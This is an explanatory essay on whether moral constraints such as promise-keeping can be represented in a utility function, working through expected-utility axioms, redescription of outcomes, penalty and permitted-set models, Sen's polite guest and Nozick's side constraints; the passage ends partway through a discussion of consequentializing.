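# Can moral constraints be represented as preferences in an agent's utility function?

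## What preferences, utility functions and moral constraints are

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences bear on what the agent chooses, or ought to choose. An agent's preferences rank the ways the world might turn out, and a utility function represents that ranking with numbers, using higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Moral rules such as "do not kill" and "keep your promises" seem instead to limit what a person may do in pursuit of her preferences, whatever those are. Philosophers call such limits moral constraints, and since at least the 1970s philosophers and economists have disagreed over whether a utility function can represent them.

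Part of the disagreement comes from the words. "Preference" means different things to different writers, and so does "represent".

### From a ranking to a number

An agent weakly prefers B to A when she considers B at least as good as A. Decision theorists usually require her preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity means that if she weakly prefers B to A and C to B, she also weakly prefers C to A. A common argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money. Someone who starts with A, and who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, will pay a little for each swap and end up with A again and less money.

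When a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, numbers can represent it. Any numbers in the right order will do, so the gaps between them carry no information and averaging them makes no sense. For example, a coin toss between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of a coin toss between options numbered 0 and 5. Renumbering the 5 as 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the result.

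To deal with risk, then, a theory needs numbers with meaningful gaps. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to get them in 1944, by looking at preferences over lotteries, that is, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. To completeness and transitivity they added two axioms:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
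- Independence: if she weakly prefers B to A, she also weakly prefers a lottery that gives B with probability p, and otherwise C, to one that gives A with probability p, and otherwise C. This must hold whatever C is.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to assign numerical utilities. Someone ranks three holidays, from worst to best, as Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. By continuity, there is some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she would find just as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, the utility of Bangkok is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

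Suppose she is now offered a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Independence allows her to replace Bangkok with the gamble she finds equally good, which turns the coin toss into a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Its expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability, is 0.375. A 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.4, so she should prefer that. Any lottery over the three cities can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the best prize and the worst, and its expected utility is the chance of getting the best.

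Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u.

If the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem implies that she chooses *as if* she were maximising expected utility. She need not calculate anything or want utility itself. The numbers are derived from her preferences, so Bangkok's utility of 0.75 does not explain why she likes it. The scale is also arbitrary. If Amsterdam were assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4 and all her choices would stay the same. For similar reasons, comparing two people's utility functions is not enough to tell which of them would gain more from a week in Cardiff.

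Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* favour the view that the representation uncovers the beliefs and desires behind the agent's preferences, because this best explains the fit. Even on this view, u would measure how much she wants Cardiff rather than being another thing she wants.

### Three readings of "preference"

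Suppose Marta has promised to sell her piano to a neighbour, Owen, for $1,000. Before he collects it, a stranger offers her $1,400. There is no written contract, Owen would never learn why the piano had gone, and Marta could use the money. She turns the stranger down, which raises the question of whether she preferred to refuse.

If a preference is a pattern of choice, a person trivially prefers whatever she chooses. Preferring one option to another means choosing it when both are available, which is roughly what economists mean by "revealed preference". Preferences are automatically complete on this reading, since a person who faces two options must end up doing one of them.

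If a preference is a desire, Marta may have preferred the $1,400, felt a pang as the stranger left, and kept her word anyway. Philosophers also disagree about what makes an attitude a desire. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, describe theories that explain desire by feelings (the thought of the thing would please you) and theories that explain it by action (you would try to get it). They also warn that a theory could rank a person's acts by how much knowledge each would bring her, and the ranking would have the form of a preference ordering even if she "doesn't care tuppence for knowledge". So an ordering that fits what a person does, or should do, need not describe anything she wants.

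The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, all-things-considered rankings. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (2012), he distinguishes comparative evaluations, which can be partial or total, from comparisons of enjoyment and from mere choices. In his example, Margaret Thatcher might object to government health care on ideological grounds and yet favour bolstering the National Health Service on political ones. Both rankings are partial, and to reach a total one she has to settle the conflict and take in every consideration she judges relevant. Hausman identifies preferences with total rankings, and in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* (2012) he rejects attempts to define them by choice or by expected advantage. Erik Angner disagrees with him in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), maintaining that economics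 can do without an explicit definition like Hausman's.

If Marta's preference is a total ranking, she has already weighed the promise in forming it, and she ranks keeping her word highest. A moral constraint then looks like one more thing that shapes preferences. Some writers think this conclusion is reached too easily, as Amartya Sen's case of the polite guest will illustrate. If her preference is instead a desire for money or comfort, the constraint is separate from it and conflicts with it.

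### Outcomes and acts

In the standard theory, a utility function assigns values to outcomes, and acts are ranked by the outcomes they might lead to. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which covers choices where the probabilities aren't given, treats an act as a list of what would happen in each possible state of the world. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella results in a "very comfortable stroll" if it stays dry and a "miserable wet stroll" if it rains. The value of the act is the sum of the utilities of the listed outcomes, each multiplied by how likely the agent thinks that state is, so a feature of the act that doesn't appear in the list can't affect its value.

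Moral constraints, by contrast, are mostly about acts. Selling to the stranger seems wrong because Marta would be breaking her promise. If her outcomes are just sums of money, $1,400 ranks above $1,000 and the promise makes no difference. But decision theory doesn't limit outcomes to money. One can write the outcome as "has $1,400 and has broken her word", and she can rank that below "has $1,000 and has kept it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory makes the same point about lying. The description of every outcome an act might have can include the fact that the act involves a lie, and the theory can even distinguish the agent's own lies from other people's. Building facts about the act or the situation into the outcome is called redescription.

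The game theorist Andrés Perea takes a broad view of consequences, in which what counts as one depends on what the player cares about. In an example from *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea 2025), you are about to walk out of an argument with your friend Barbara, and you would slam the door if you thought she would have started shouting had you stayed. Since you are leaving, she will never get the chance to shout. You therefore care about something besides consequences, unless consequences include what Barbara would have done as well as what actually happens.

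Even on this broad account, an agent's preferences may not be representable by a utility function. Perea constructs a three-player game in which one player ranks strategies solely by the probabilities of their consequences, but no assignment of utilities to those consequences fits the ranking.

Another worry is that if redescribing the options can make any seemingly inconsistent choice consistent, expected utility theory rules nothing out. Some theorists respond by limiting which differences between outcomes a reasonable agent may care about. Others accept that the theory rules nothing out, and use it to organise what we know about a person's beliefs and desires rather than as a standard she could fail to meet.

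### Constraints in morality and in optimisation

A moral constraint, as the term is used here, is a requirement that rules out certain acts even when doing them would bring about more of what the agent values or of what is morally valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the most familiar accounts of duty, on which some choices are wrong no matter how good their effects. On these accounts, each person must obey a moral norm herself rather than bring about as much obedience to it as possible. For example, Marta should keep her promise to Owen even if breaking it would lead two other people to keep theirs.

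The mathematical meaning of "constraint" is a helpful comparison. Rockafellar's *Basic Issues in Lagrangian Optimization* describes an optimisation problem as having a function to minimise or maximise and a set of feasible points over which to do it. The constraints determine the set and are not part of the function. Suppose a fishing boat's profit from x tonnes of fish is 10x − x², in hundreds of dollars. Without a quota, the skipper lands 5 tonnes and makes $2,500. Under a quota of 3 tonnes, she lands 3 and makes $2,100. The quota changes the range of permitted catches but not the profit formula.

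Fining the skipper for every tonne above 3 can also make her stop there, without any quota. At 3 tonnes, the marginal profit is 4 per tonne, so a fine of at least 4 per tonne removes any gain from catching more. The textbook chapter *Convex Algorithms chap 1* (2019) describes this technique, called an exact penalty function, which turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the same solution. Rockafellar also shows a more extreme version that assigns an infinite cost to any point outside the feasible set. He is wary of relying on prices in general, though, because the method depends on convexity, which guarantees that a solution no small change could improve is the best one overall. Without convexity, "just about everything can go wrong".

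In mathematics, replacing a constraint with a penalty is routine when the conditions hold, but it does not follow that moral constraints can be replaced in the same way. A fine has to be large enough to outweigh a particular profit. An infinite moral penalty causes problems when an act carries a small chance of killing someone, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only finite utilities. Moral constraints also differ from limits on what is feasible. Marta is able to sell to the stranger, so modeling her promise as a limit on her options means that she does not treat selling to him as an option.

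### One promise, written two ways

We can now model Marta's promise as a penalty or as a removed option. For simplicity, we assume her utility equals the dollars she receives.

In the penalty version, she subtracts $500 from any outcome in which she has broken her word. Selling to the stranger is then worth $1,400 − $500 = $900 and selling to Owen is worth $1,000, so she sells to Owen. In the removed-option version, she rules out every act that breaks a promise, then picks the most profitable of the rest. Only the sale to Owen is left, so she sells to him. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, develops a model with this structure for people who regard some duties as absolute. Each outcome has a "duty value", and the agent rules out acts whose expected duty value is too low, then maximises ordinary expected value over the rest.

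Marta keeps her promise in both versions, so both pass the test of *same choices*. A representation passes this test if, in a fixed situation, it leads the agent to choose the acts that the constraint requires.

The test of *same choices under change* is whether that agreement holds when the options, stakes, probabilities or available information change. If the stranger's offer rises to $1,600, the penalty version values breaking the promise at 1,100, so Marta sells to the stranger. In the removed-option version, she still sells to Owen. A larger penalty would restore agreement in this case, and if offers could never exceed some known sum, a large enough penalty would restore it for every possible offer. Without such a limit, a high enough offer would outweigh any finite penalty.

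This does not always count in favour of removing the option, because a representation has to match the constraint people actually accept, and some constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake. Suppose Marta needs the stranger's money for an operation that will save her daughter's life. Most people would say that she may break a promise about a piano, but a model that removes that option cannot allow it. Or suppose she is unsure whether a half-remembered chat with Owen amounted to a promise at all. If she puts the chance at one in five, the penalty version subtracts an expected $100 from the value of the act, whereas the removed-option version needs a further rule about how likely a breach must be before the act is ruled out.

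In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2017) describe a moral theory's verdicts by a function that assigns to each situation the set of options permissible in it. Agreement in one situation means agreement on one value of that function, and agreement under change means agreement on all its values. They also explain why redescription needs a limit. If the description of an option includes everything about the situation, no option appears in two situations, so a ranking can reproduce any set of verdicts simply by listing them. Such a ranking gives no guidance on cases not yet on the list.

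A representation passes the test of *same reasons* if it keeps the explanation of why an act is required or forbidden. It can fail this test even when the verdicts agree completely. Marta would say she sold to Owen because she had promised him. The penalty version represents this as a loss of 500, which could equally represent dread of an awkward meeting on the stairs. Dietrich and List complain that the answer "because x is better than y" only invites the question of what makes x better. They instead represent a theory by the properties it treats as relevant in each situation, together with a ranking of sets of those properties.

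We probably can't identify those properties from choices alone. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who picks coffee over peppermint tea for the taste, where the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which she chooses by the colour of the cup predicts the same choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether the loss matters. Dietrich and List compare moral theories that agree on every verdict to scientific theories that fit all the same observations. They cite Jamie Dreier as someone who sees little at stake between such moral theories, but they think anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should care which explanation is correct.

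How much weight each test deserves depends on what the utility function is for. Economists want to predict what people will do when prices or information change, so a model that fits only the situation in which they estimated it is of little use to them. Many moral philosophers want to know whether an ethics of duty is a real rival to an ethics of good outcomes or the same verdicts in another notation, so they care mostly about the reasons behind the verdicts. Contract theorists ground morality in what people would or could agree to, and some hope to show that even agents with no moral motives would accept constraints on their own conduct. If they succeed, even a person indifferent to morality has grounds to keep her promises. But their argument has to start from preferences that contain no penalty for promise-breaking, because otherwise it assumes its conclusion.

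## Sen's polite guest: when every aim counts as a preference

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who finds a single apple in the fruit basket. She would enjoy it, but someone else might want it, so she takes nothing. If the basket held two apples, she would take one. Her choices seem sensible, but they break one of the simplest conditions that economists place on consistent choice.

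The condition, contraction consistency, requires that whatever a person chooses from a large set of options, she also chooses from any smaller set that still contains it. Offered two apples, a and b, or nothing, the guest chooses a. If b is removed, she chooses nothing, even though a is still available.

No utility function over "nothing", "a" and "b" fits both choices. Her choice from the full basket means that the utility of "a" is at least as high as the utility of "nothing", and her choice from the smaller basket means the opposite. The two utilities would have to be equal, which would make her indifferent, but an indifferent guest would sometimes take the last apple and Sen's guest never does. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) explain in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that choices violating contraction consistency cannot come from maximising any ranking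 of the options, transitive or not.

Economists call such choices menu-dependent, because whether the guest takes an option depends on what else is on offer. Sen also described a person who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so she picks the medium slice when there are three sizes and the small one when the largest is missing. Another person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays away if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

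The tea case has the same form as the apple case but a different explanation. The invited person learns something about her host from the offer of cocaine. The economist Walter Bossert treats her original choice as one made under uncertainty, since "going to tea" could mean tea in a house with or without cocaine. Suppose she ranks tea in a drug-free house first, then staying at home, then tea in a house with cocaine, and taking cocaine last. If she is willing to risk going when she knows nothing about the host, both her choices follow from that one ranking. So a breach of contraction consistency does not by itself show that someone is following a norm. The apple guest, however, learns nothing about apples or her host from the second apple. It matters to her because taking the first one no longer deprives anybody.

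### Splitting the outcome or narrowing the menu

One way to repair the theory is to redescribe the outcomes, replacing "takes a" with "takes an apple and leaves one" and "takes the last apple". The guest prefers the first to taking nothing, and taking nothing to the second. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 then reproduce all her choices, and also predict that she will take an apple from a basket of five.

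Contraction consistency no longer applies, because the small menu now contains an outcome, taking the last apple, that the large menu lacks, so neither menu is a subset of the other. Baccelli and Mongin call this way of saving the axiom logically trivial. They think that after a successful redescription, the axiom and the guest's other preferences should together require the choice, not just permit it, just as a good explanation implies what it explains.

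The description of the outcome must also include who does the choosing. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. His example is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. You would be delighted if the host put you in it, but you would not rush to claim it yourself. Similarly, the guest may happily eat the last apple if her host puts it on her plate. The outcome she ranks low must therefore be something like "takes the last apple herself" rather than the coarser "ends up with the last apple".

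Sen's article also contains a different repair, which leaves the outcomes unchanged. The guest first uses her rule to eliminate the options it forbids, then picks the one she likes best from those that remain. When there is one apple, the rule permits only taking nothing, so she takes nothing. When there are two, it permits every option, so she takes an apple. In both cases she prefers having an apple to having none.

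Bossert and his fellow economist Kotaro Suzumura later developed a model of this type, in which a function lists the forbidden options in each menu. Most of ordinary choice theory still holds in it. Baccelli and Mongin adapt contraction consistency to the model. They compare permitted sets instead of whole menus, and they require a person to repeat an earlier choice only where her norm still allows it. The guest satisfies the adapted condition, but again only because it never applies, since her norm forbids a when a is the last apple.

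Both repairs yield the same choices in the original case, but they can differ when the guest's hunger changes, as the two models of Marta's promise did when circumstances changed. Under the redescribed ranking, enough hunger will outweigh her finite distaste for taking the last apple, while the permitted-set model still rules it out. They also describe her state of mind differently. She prefers taking nothing under the redescribed ranking, whereas under the permitted-set model she would prefer the apple and is holding back. Sen grants that a suitably menu-dependent ranking can mimic a self-imposed restriction, so that she chooses "as if" she had the ranking, but he denies that this makes the restriction a preference. Joseph Heath's later theory of norms starts from a similar distinction.

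### Which differences may split an outcome

If we may split outcomes wherever we like, we can make any choices look consistent. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice's preferences are circular: he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Once we count these as two different outcomes, his preferences form a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

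Redescribing the options can remove any circle of preferences. If each option's description includes the alternative to it, no option ever appears in two comparisons, so no one's choices can violate transitivity. The psychologist Amos Tversky complained in 1975 that a theory with no limits on reinterpretation is "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different if and only if some difference between them "makes it rational to have a preference". He also considers letting people distinguish outcomes however they like, but requiring them to be indifferent between those outcomes unless there is a rational ground for preferring one. Under either rule, some preferences are irrational in themselves, even if they fit well with the person's other preferences.

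This is a large concession for anyone who follows David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans think that reason requires only that preferences be consistent. Broome argues that they cannot hold this position, because the consistency requirement rules nothing out unless redescription is limited, and any such limit makes rationality depend partly on the content of preferences.

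The same point applies to turning the guest's politeness into a preference. A second guest might refuse apples whenever the basket holds an odd number. Like Sen's guest, she would take nothing from a basket of one and an apple from a basket of two. A ranking that puts "takes an apple from an odd-numbered basket" at the bottom fits all her choices. Broome can accept the polite guest's redescription and reject the odd-number guest's only if he judges that it is rational to care about taking the last apple but not about odd numbers. The obvious ground for this judgement is that other people may want the apple. So the reason behind the norm helps determine which outcomes the utility function may distinguish, before anyone assigns utilities.

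How much rationality restricts redescription depends on what "rational" means. Baccelli and Mongin separate a thin sense, in which a person's choices need only cohere given her desires and beliefs, from a thick sense, in which the desires and beliefs must themselves be justifiable. They think decision theory mostly needs the thin sense. Someone using the thin sense would check that the guest's choices make sense given that she wants to be polite, without asking whether politeness was appropriate at that table. But a guest who cares about odd numbers can also choose coherently. The thin sense therefore counts both guests as rational, and only the thick sense restricts redescription much.

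Jamie Dreier looks for a limit in the agent's own attitudes. An observer may be able to make sense of Maurice's choices by supposing that he doesn't want to look cowardly. But his preferences are irrational if he has never noticed the circle or doesn't care how the alternatives are related. Dreier proposes to ask him whether he would rather stay at home having turned down Rome or go mountaineering, a comparison that no one could ever offer him as a choice.

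Mamou replies with a character called Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences for a different reason. She loves skiing and cities, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she would rather be in the mountains than at home whatever the alternative was, so she gives the wrong answer to Dreier's question. Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent, and provides no way to check whether it does.

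For a case as simple as the guest's, asking her is probably good enough. Baccelli and Mongin also lean towards distinguishing outcomes by the agent's actual preferences, with Broome's principle as a stopgap when nobody can question the agent. But they draw a warning from a problem about risk posed by the economist Maurice Allais. You first choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Then you choose between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Allais thought it reasonable to choose the certain 100 million first and the chance of 500 million second, but this pair of choices violates the independence axiom.

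A redescriber can say that winning nothing after giving up a certain fortune is a different outcome, "nothing, with regret". Baccelli and Mongin check whether a developed theory of such feelings supports this. They treat the choices as bets on one numbered ball drawn from an urn of a hundred. If regret compares what you got with what the other option would have paid on the same ball, the possible regrets are identical in the two problems, so regret gives you no reason to choose differently in them. Disappointment, which compares what you got with the average value of your own gamble, works better. A losing ball leaves you 139 million short of the average in the first problem and only 50 million short in the second, so a very cautious person would choose as Allais did. But a theory that includes disappointment violates the sure-thing principle, the version of independence that the redescription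 was meant to save. A phrase like "with regret" can therefore make an axiom look safe when no worked-out account of regret would make it so.

### From aims to preferences

Another argument for treating constraints as preferences does not depend on menus. The guest leaves the apple on purpose, and anyone who acts on purpose has an aim. Having an aim means favouring some state of affairs, and a utility function is supposed to cover all the states of affairs an agent favours. So whatever motivated the guest already belongs in her utility function, and a moral constraint can motivate a person only by being one of her preferences.

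It is hard to deny that purposeful action has an aim. Brandom (2011), in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?*, says that we specify a possible reason for an action by naming a goal, which is a kind of state of affairs, and that the action succeeds if it brings about a state of that kind. This works well for posting a letter, but it is less clear what success would be for the guest. If her aim is for someone else to eat the apple, she has failed if it ends up in the bin, though she would probably still think she had behaved properly. If her aim is not to take the last apple, she succeeds simply by leaving it. That aim fits her better, but it is a state of affairs only in the sense that her own act is one, so the argument relies on redescription after all.

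Donald Davidson's 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* is the usual source for the link between aims and attitudes. Davidson holds that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. The guest has a pro attitude towards considerate acts and believes that leaving the apple is one. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because Davidson counts moral views and social conventions as pro attitudes, along with urges and wants. Showing that the guest has a pro attitude therefore doesn't show that her principle resembles her liking for apples.

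Michael Smith's 1987 article *The Humean Theory of Motivation* gives a stronger argument, based on what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief should change when it fails to match the world, so if you believe there are two apples and see only one, you should give up the belief. A desire that there be two apples can survive seeing only one, and it disposes you to get another. Smith reasons that to be moved by a reason is to have a goal, that a goal is a state of mind the world is supposed to match, and that such a state is a desire. On this view a desire need not involve any feeling, so the fact that the guest felt drawn only to the apple is no objection.

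The guest might still insist that she did not want to leave the apple. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory discusses a similar case, in which a woman with bad teeth says she doesn't want to go to the dentist but may then get into a taxi and say "I want to go to the dentist, please." Gregory explains that her first remark was only about the pain, and that all things considered she does want to go. He also warns against judging a desire's strength by how often it comes to mind. He thinks about bacon sandwiches more often than about avoiding torturing people, but his desire to avoid torturing people is far stronger. Likewise, the guest can want the apple vividly but want to be considerate more strongly.

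Gregory's own theory, however, is that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. He thinks a single state of mind can have both directions of fit, because it should respond to evidence about reasons and can also move a person to act. If he is right, the guest does want to leave the apple, and her desire is the belief that other people's wishes give her a reason to leave it. Her utility function would then record her beliefs about her reasons.

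Thomas Nagel had already questioned the explanatory role of such desires in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Some desires, like hunger, come over us. We arrive at others by deciding, as when a hungry person finds the fridge empty and wants to go shopping. Nagel calls this second kind motivated desires. Whenever someone pursues a goal for a reason, it is true that she wants to achieve it, but this may be true only because the reason moved her. Nagel compares this with logic. A person who infers "the street is wet" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" must in some sense accept the rule of inference, but her acceptance is not a third premise that the inference depends on.

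Suppose the host mentions another bowl of apples in the kitchen. The guest now takes the apple, because her wish to leave it depended on a reason that no longer applies. A Humean can answer that she had a deeper desire all along, to be considerate. That may be true of some guests, but intentional action doesn't require it, since Nagel can say that she counts as wanting to be considerate because other people's wishes move her. John Rawls later described "principle-dependent" desires, whose content we cannot state without mentioning a principle. A wish to do what politeness requires is a plausible example.

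Smith and Nagel can both be right here. A motivated desire is still a state that the world is supposed to match, so Smith may count it as a desire and a utility function may include it. But Nagel's cases undermine the inference that the constraint began as a desire. Knowing the guest's reason for leaving the last apple also lets us make a good guess about what she will do when she hears about the kitchen, or when she visits a family who take uneaten food as an insult, which we could not do if we knew only that she assigns a low number to taking it.

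The argument is weakest where it moves from having a desire to having a utility function. A utility function compares every option with every other, but the guest's aim of being considerate doesn't settle how hungry she would have to be to give in, or whether any amount of hunger would make her. The guest who narrows her menu also has an aim, which is to stay within the rule, and she pursues it by discarding options without weighing them. Sen adds that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. He mentions Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. A sensible ass would intentionally eat one without having concluded that it is at least as good as the other, so an intentional choice doesn't always depend on a ranking.

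### What the broad definition costs

One could still stipulate that a person prefers whatever she intentionally chooses. This usage is coherent and convenient for some purposes, but it makes claims about preferences less informative.

The loss of predictive content concerns even economists who favour putting morality into the utility function, such as Isaac (1997) in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*. Some critics want to give people two utilities, one for pleasure and one for morality, to keep the two distinct. Isaac replies that a theory that predicts choices has to specify what people do when the two conflict, and that any consistent answer can be written as a single function. He also doesn't think that including moral motives in the function makes them selfish. He cites the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who saw that my desire for your good does not become a desire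 for my own good merely because it is mine.

Yet Isaac also insists that "people maximise utility" predicts nothing until we add limits on what gives them utility. His example is tipping a waiter in a restaurant one will never visit again. If we explained this by a "taste for tipping", we would need a new taste for every new puzzle. A taste for fair exchange explains tipping and much other behaviour, so evidence about one kind of case bears on the rest. To find tastes of this kind, economists have to learn about the norms people follow. For example, an observer who records only the sizes of the slices will find the polite cake-eater erratic, but could predict her next choice if he knew the convention "never pick the largest piece".

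Isaac points out that people may follow a rule even where its purpose does not apply. If the host is about to throw the last apple away, a guest who cares about leaving it for others will take it, but a guest with an ingrained habit of refusing may still refuse. Economists can fit a utility function to the habit if it is regular enough, and Isaac accepts that they may then predict well but understand less. They first need to find out which kind of guest they are dealing with, and they can't learn that from a single refusal when the basket is an ordinary one.

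The stipulation also makes it impossible to act against one's own preferences. Brandom considers a smoker who says she prefers health to illness, believes that smoking causes illness, and lights a cigarette. If her preferences are whatever her choices reveal, she preferred to smoke, and there is no weakness of will to explain. Brandom thinks we should instead treat what people say as separate evidence of what they prefer, so that we can say her preferences conflict and perhaps that she is acting irrationally. Gregory gets a similar result by distinguishing desire from motivation. His smoker wants to quit but cannot bring herself to do it.

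People often fall short of moral standards they accept. A guest who snatches the last apple and is later ashamed believes she has done so. Under a theory that identifies her preferences with her choices, she did exactly what she preferred, and her shame would have to be treated as a separate fact about her. If we instead define preferences as all-things-considered judgements, she can act against her preferences, but we can no longer infer them from what she does.

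### Sympathy, commitment and other people's goals

When a person chooses one option over another, economists often infer that it makes her better off. This inference fails if she may have chosen it on moral principle. That was a main theme of Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977), which distinguishes two kinds of concern for other people. In sympathy, their condition affects your own welfare. In commitment, you act for them, or on a principle, even though you expect another available act to be better for you. If hearing about torture makes you ill, your wish to stop it involves sympathy. Your concern is commitment if hearing about torture leaves you feeling no worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it.

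Sen illustrates the difference with two boys and two apples, one large and one small. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first protests that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have picked. When he says the small one, the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got it. That would be a good reply if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend with the large one. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, and would have minded getting the smaller apple.

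Marta's refusal of the extra $400 for her piano could belong to either type. If Owen's disappointment would have spoiled the money for her, keeping her promise may have been best for her. If she kept it only because she had given her word, she is $400 poorer with nothing to make up for it. An economist who treats every choice as a sign of welfare will report a gain in both cases. Because a committed choice can leave the chooser worse off, Sen called it "counterpreferential." He thought that a person whose interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices could all be represented by a single ranking would be something of a fool. He suggested also describing people by their rankings of rankings. For instance, someone who wishes she liked vegetarian food more ranks a set of tastes she does not have above her own.

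Daniel Hausman replies that Sen has shown that economists are wrong about welfare, but not that people choose against their preferences. Since he takes preferences to be total rankings, he can say that Marta prefers to keep her promise, whether out of sympathy, principle or both. He thinks we can infer welfare from preference only when people are judging what is good for themselves and are well informed about it. His view mostly keeps economists' usual model of choice, in which beliefs and preferences determine what people do.

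Sen objects that this usage makes one word cover too many things. A reader who learns that Marta "prefers" to keep her promise will tend to assume that she likes doing so or benefits from it. That is a real danger, but careful writers can avoid it, and on welfare Sen and Hausman seem to disagree mostly about vocabulary. Hausman's total ranking can include Marta's promise without implying that she gains by keeping it. We could not tell from the ranking alone how much of it was due to the promise, though Hausman does not use it for that purpose.

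Philip Pettit raises a more fundamental objection to Sen's later view that a committed person may act against her own goals as well as her own welfare. He thinks this could mean two things. Commitment might modify a person's goals, when she adjusts them to take account of other people's aims. Pettit finds this familiar and easy for decision theory to represent. Or commitment might displace her goals, so that she acts on someone else's without making them hers. Pettit thinks this makes no sense, because to act intentionally is to pursue a goal of one's own.

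In his answer, Sen describes an airline passenger in a window seat who is enjoying the sun. Her neighbour asks her to pull down the shade so that he can see the computer game he is playing. She thinks the game is silly and that he would do better to read the news, but she pulls down the shade anyway. According to Sen, she limits the pursuit of her own goals because she recognises that other people have goals too, without adopting her neighbour's goal as her own.

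If she had taken on his goal, we would expect her to serve it in other ways, such as by lending him a charger or suggesting a better move, but she doesn't. Pettit can say that she has a different goal of her own, to go along with reasonable requests, and a utility function can assign a value to achieving it. But what she will do on her next flight to achieve this goal depends on which requests are reasonable, and we could not work that out from a list of everything else she wants.

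## One killing that would prevent five

The airline passenger gives up only a little sunshine, but moral philosophers who ask whether constraints can be preferences usually discuss cases in which more people die if the agent obeys the constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes one from Christopher Howard, in which the mafia will kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth. Suppose the mafia makes this threat to Vera, and Karl is the gunman who will kill the five. Common-sense morality forbids Vera to kill, even if she knows that Karl will carry out the threat.

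Vera's refusal is harder to explain as a preference than the guest's. The guest leaves an apple so that somebody else can have it. If Vera refuses because she thinks murder is terrible, it is odd that she lets five murders happen rather than commit one.

### A goal or a side constraint

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described two ways to care about rights. One is to adopt the goal of minimizing rights violations. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but replaces total happiness with the total number of violations. Vera would then have to kill, because one violation is fewer than five. The other is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what Vera may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations.

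*Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (Hammerton, 2017) compares two rules that show the same contrast: "Each agent must not kill innocent people" and "Each agent must minimize the killing of innocent people." They conflict only when a killing would prevent other killings. Philosophers call the minimising rule agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same aim. The other rule is agent-relative because it gives Vera the aim that *she* not kill and Karl the aim that *he* not kill.

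Nozick also noticed that a constraint can be disguised as a goal. If Vera's goal is to minimise violations, but her own count infinitely more than other people's, then no number of murders by Karl could outweigh one of hers, so she would refuse. Nozick thought this gimmicky and wanted to define constraints in a way that excluded it. Later philosophers have taken the idea more seriously and call it consequentializing, which means ranking outcomes so that "bring about the best outcome" gives the verdicts of a theory that is not about outcomes. Jamie Dreier does this by redescribing outcomes to include whatever features of the act the theory treats as relevant.

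### One ranking for everyone

The simplest attempt to represent a constraint against murder as a preference uses a single ranking that everybody shares, on which murders are bad in themselves. It fails because five murders are worse than one, other things being equal, so the ranking favors committing one murder to prevent five, which the constraint forbids.

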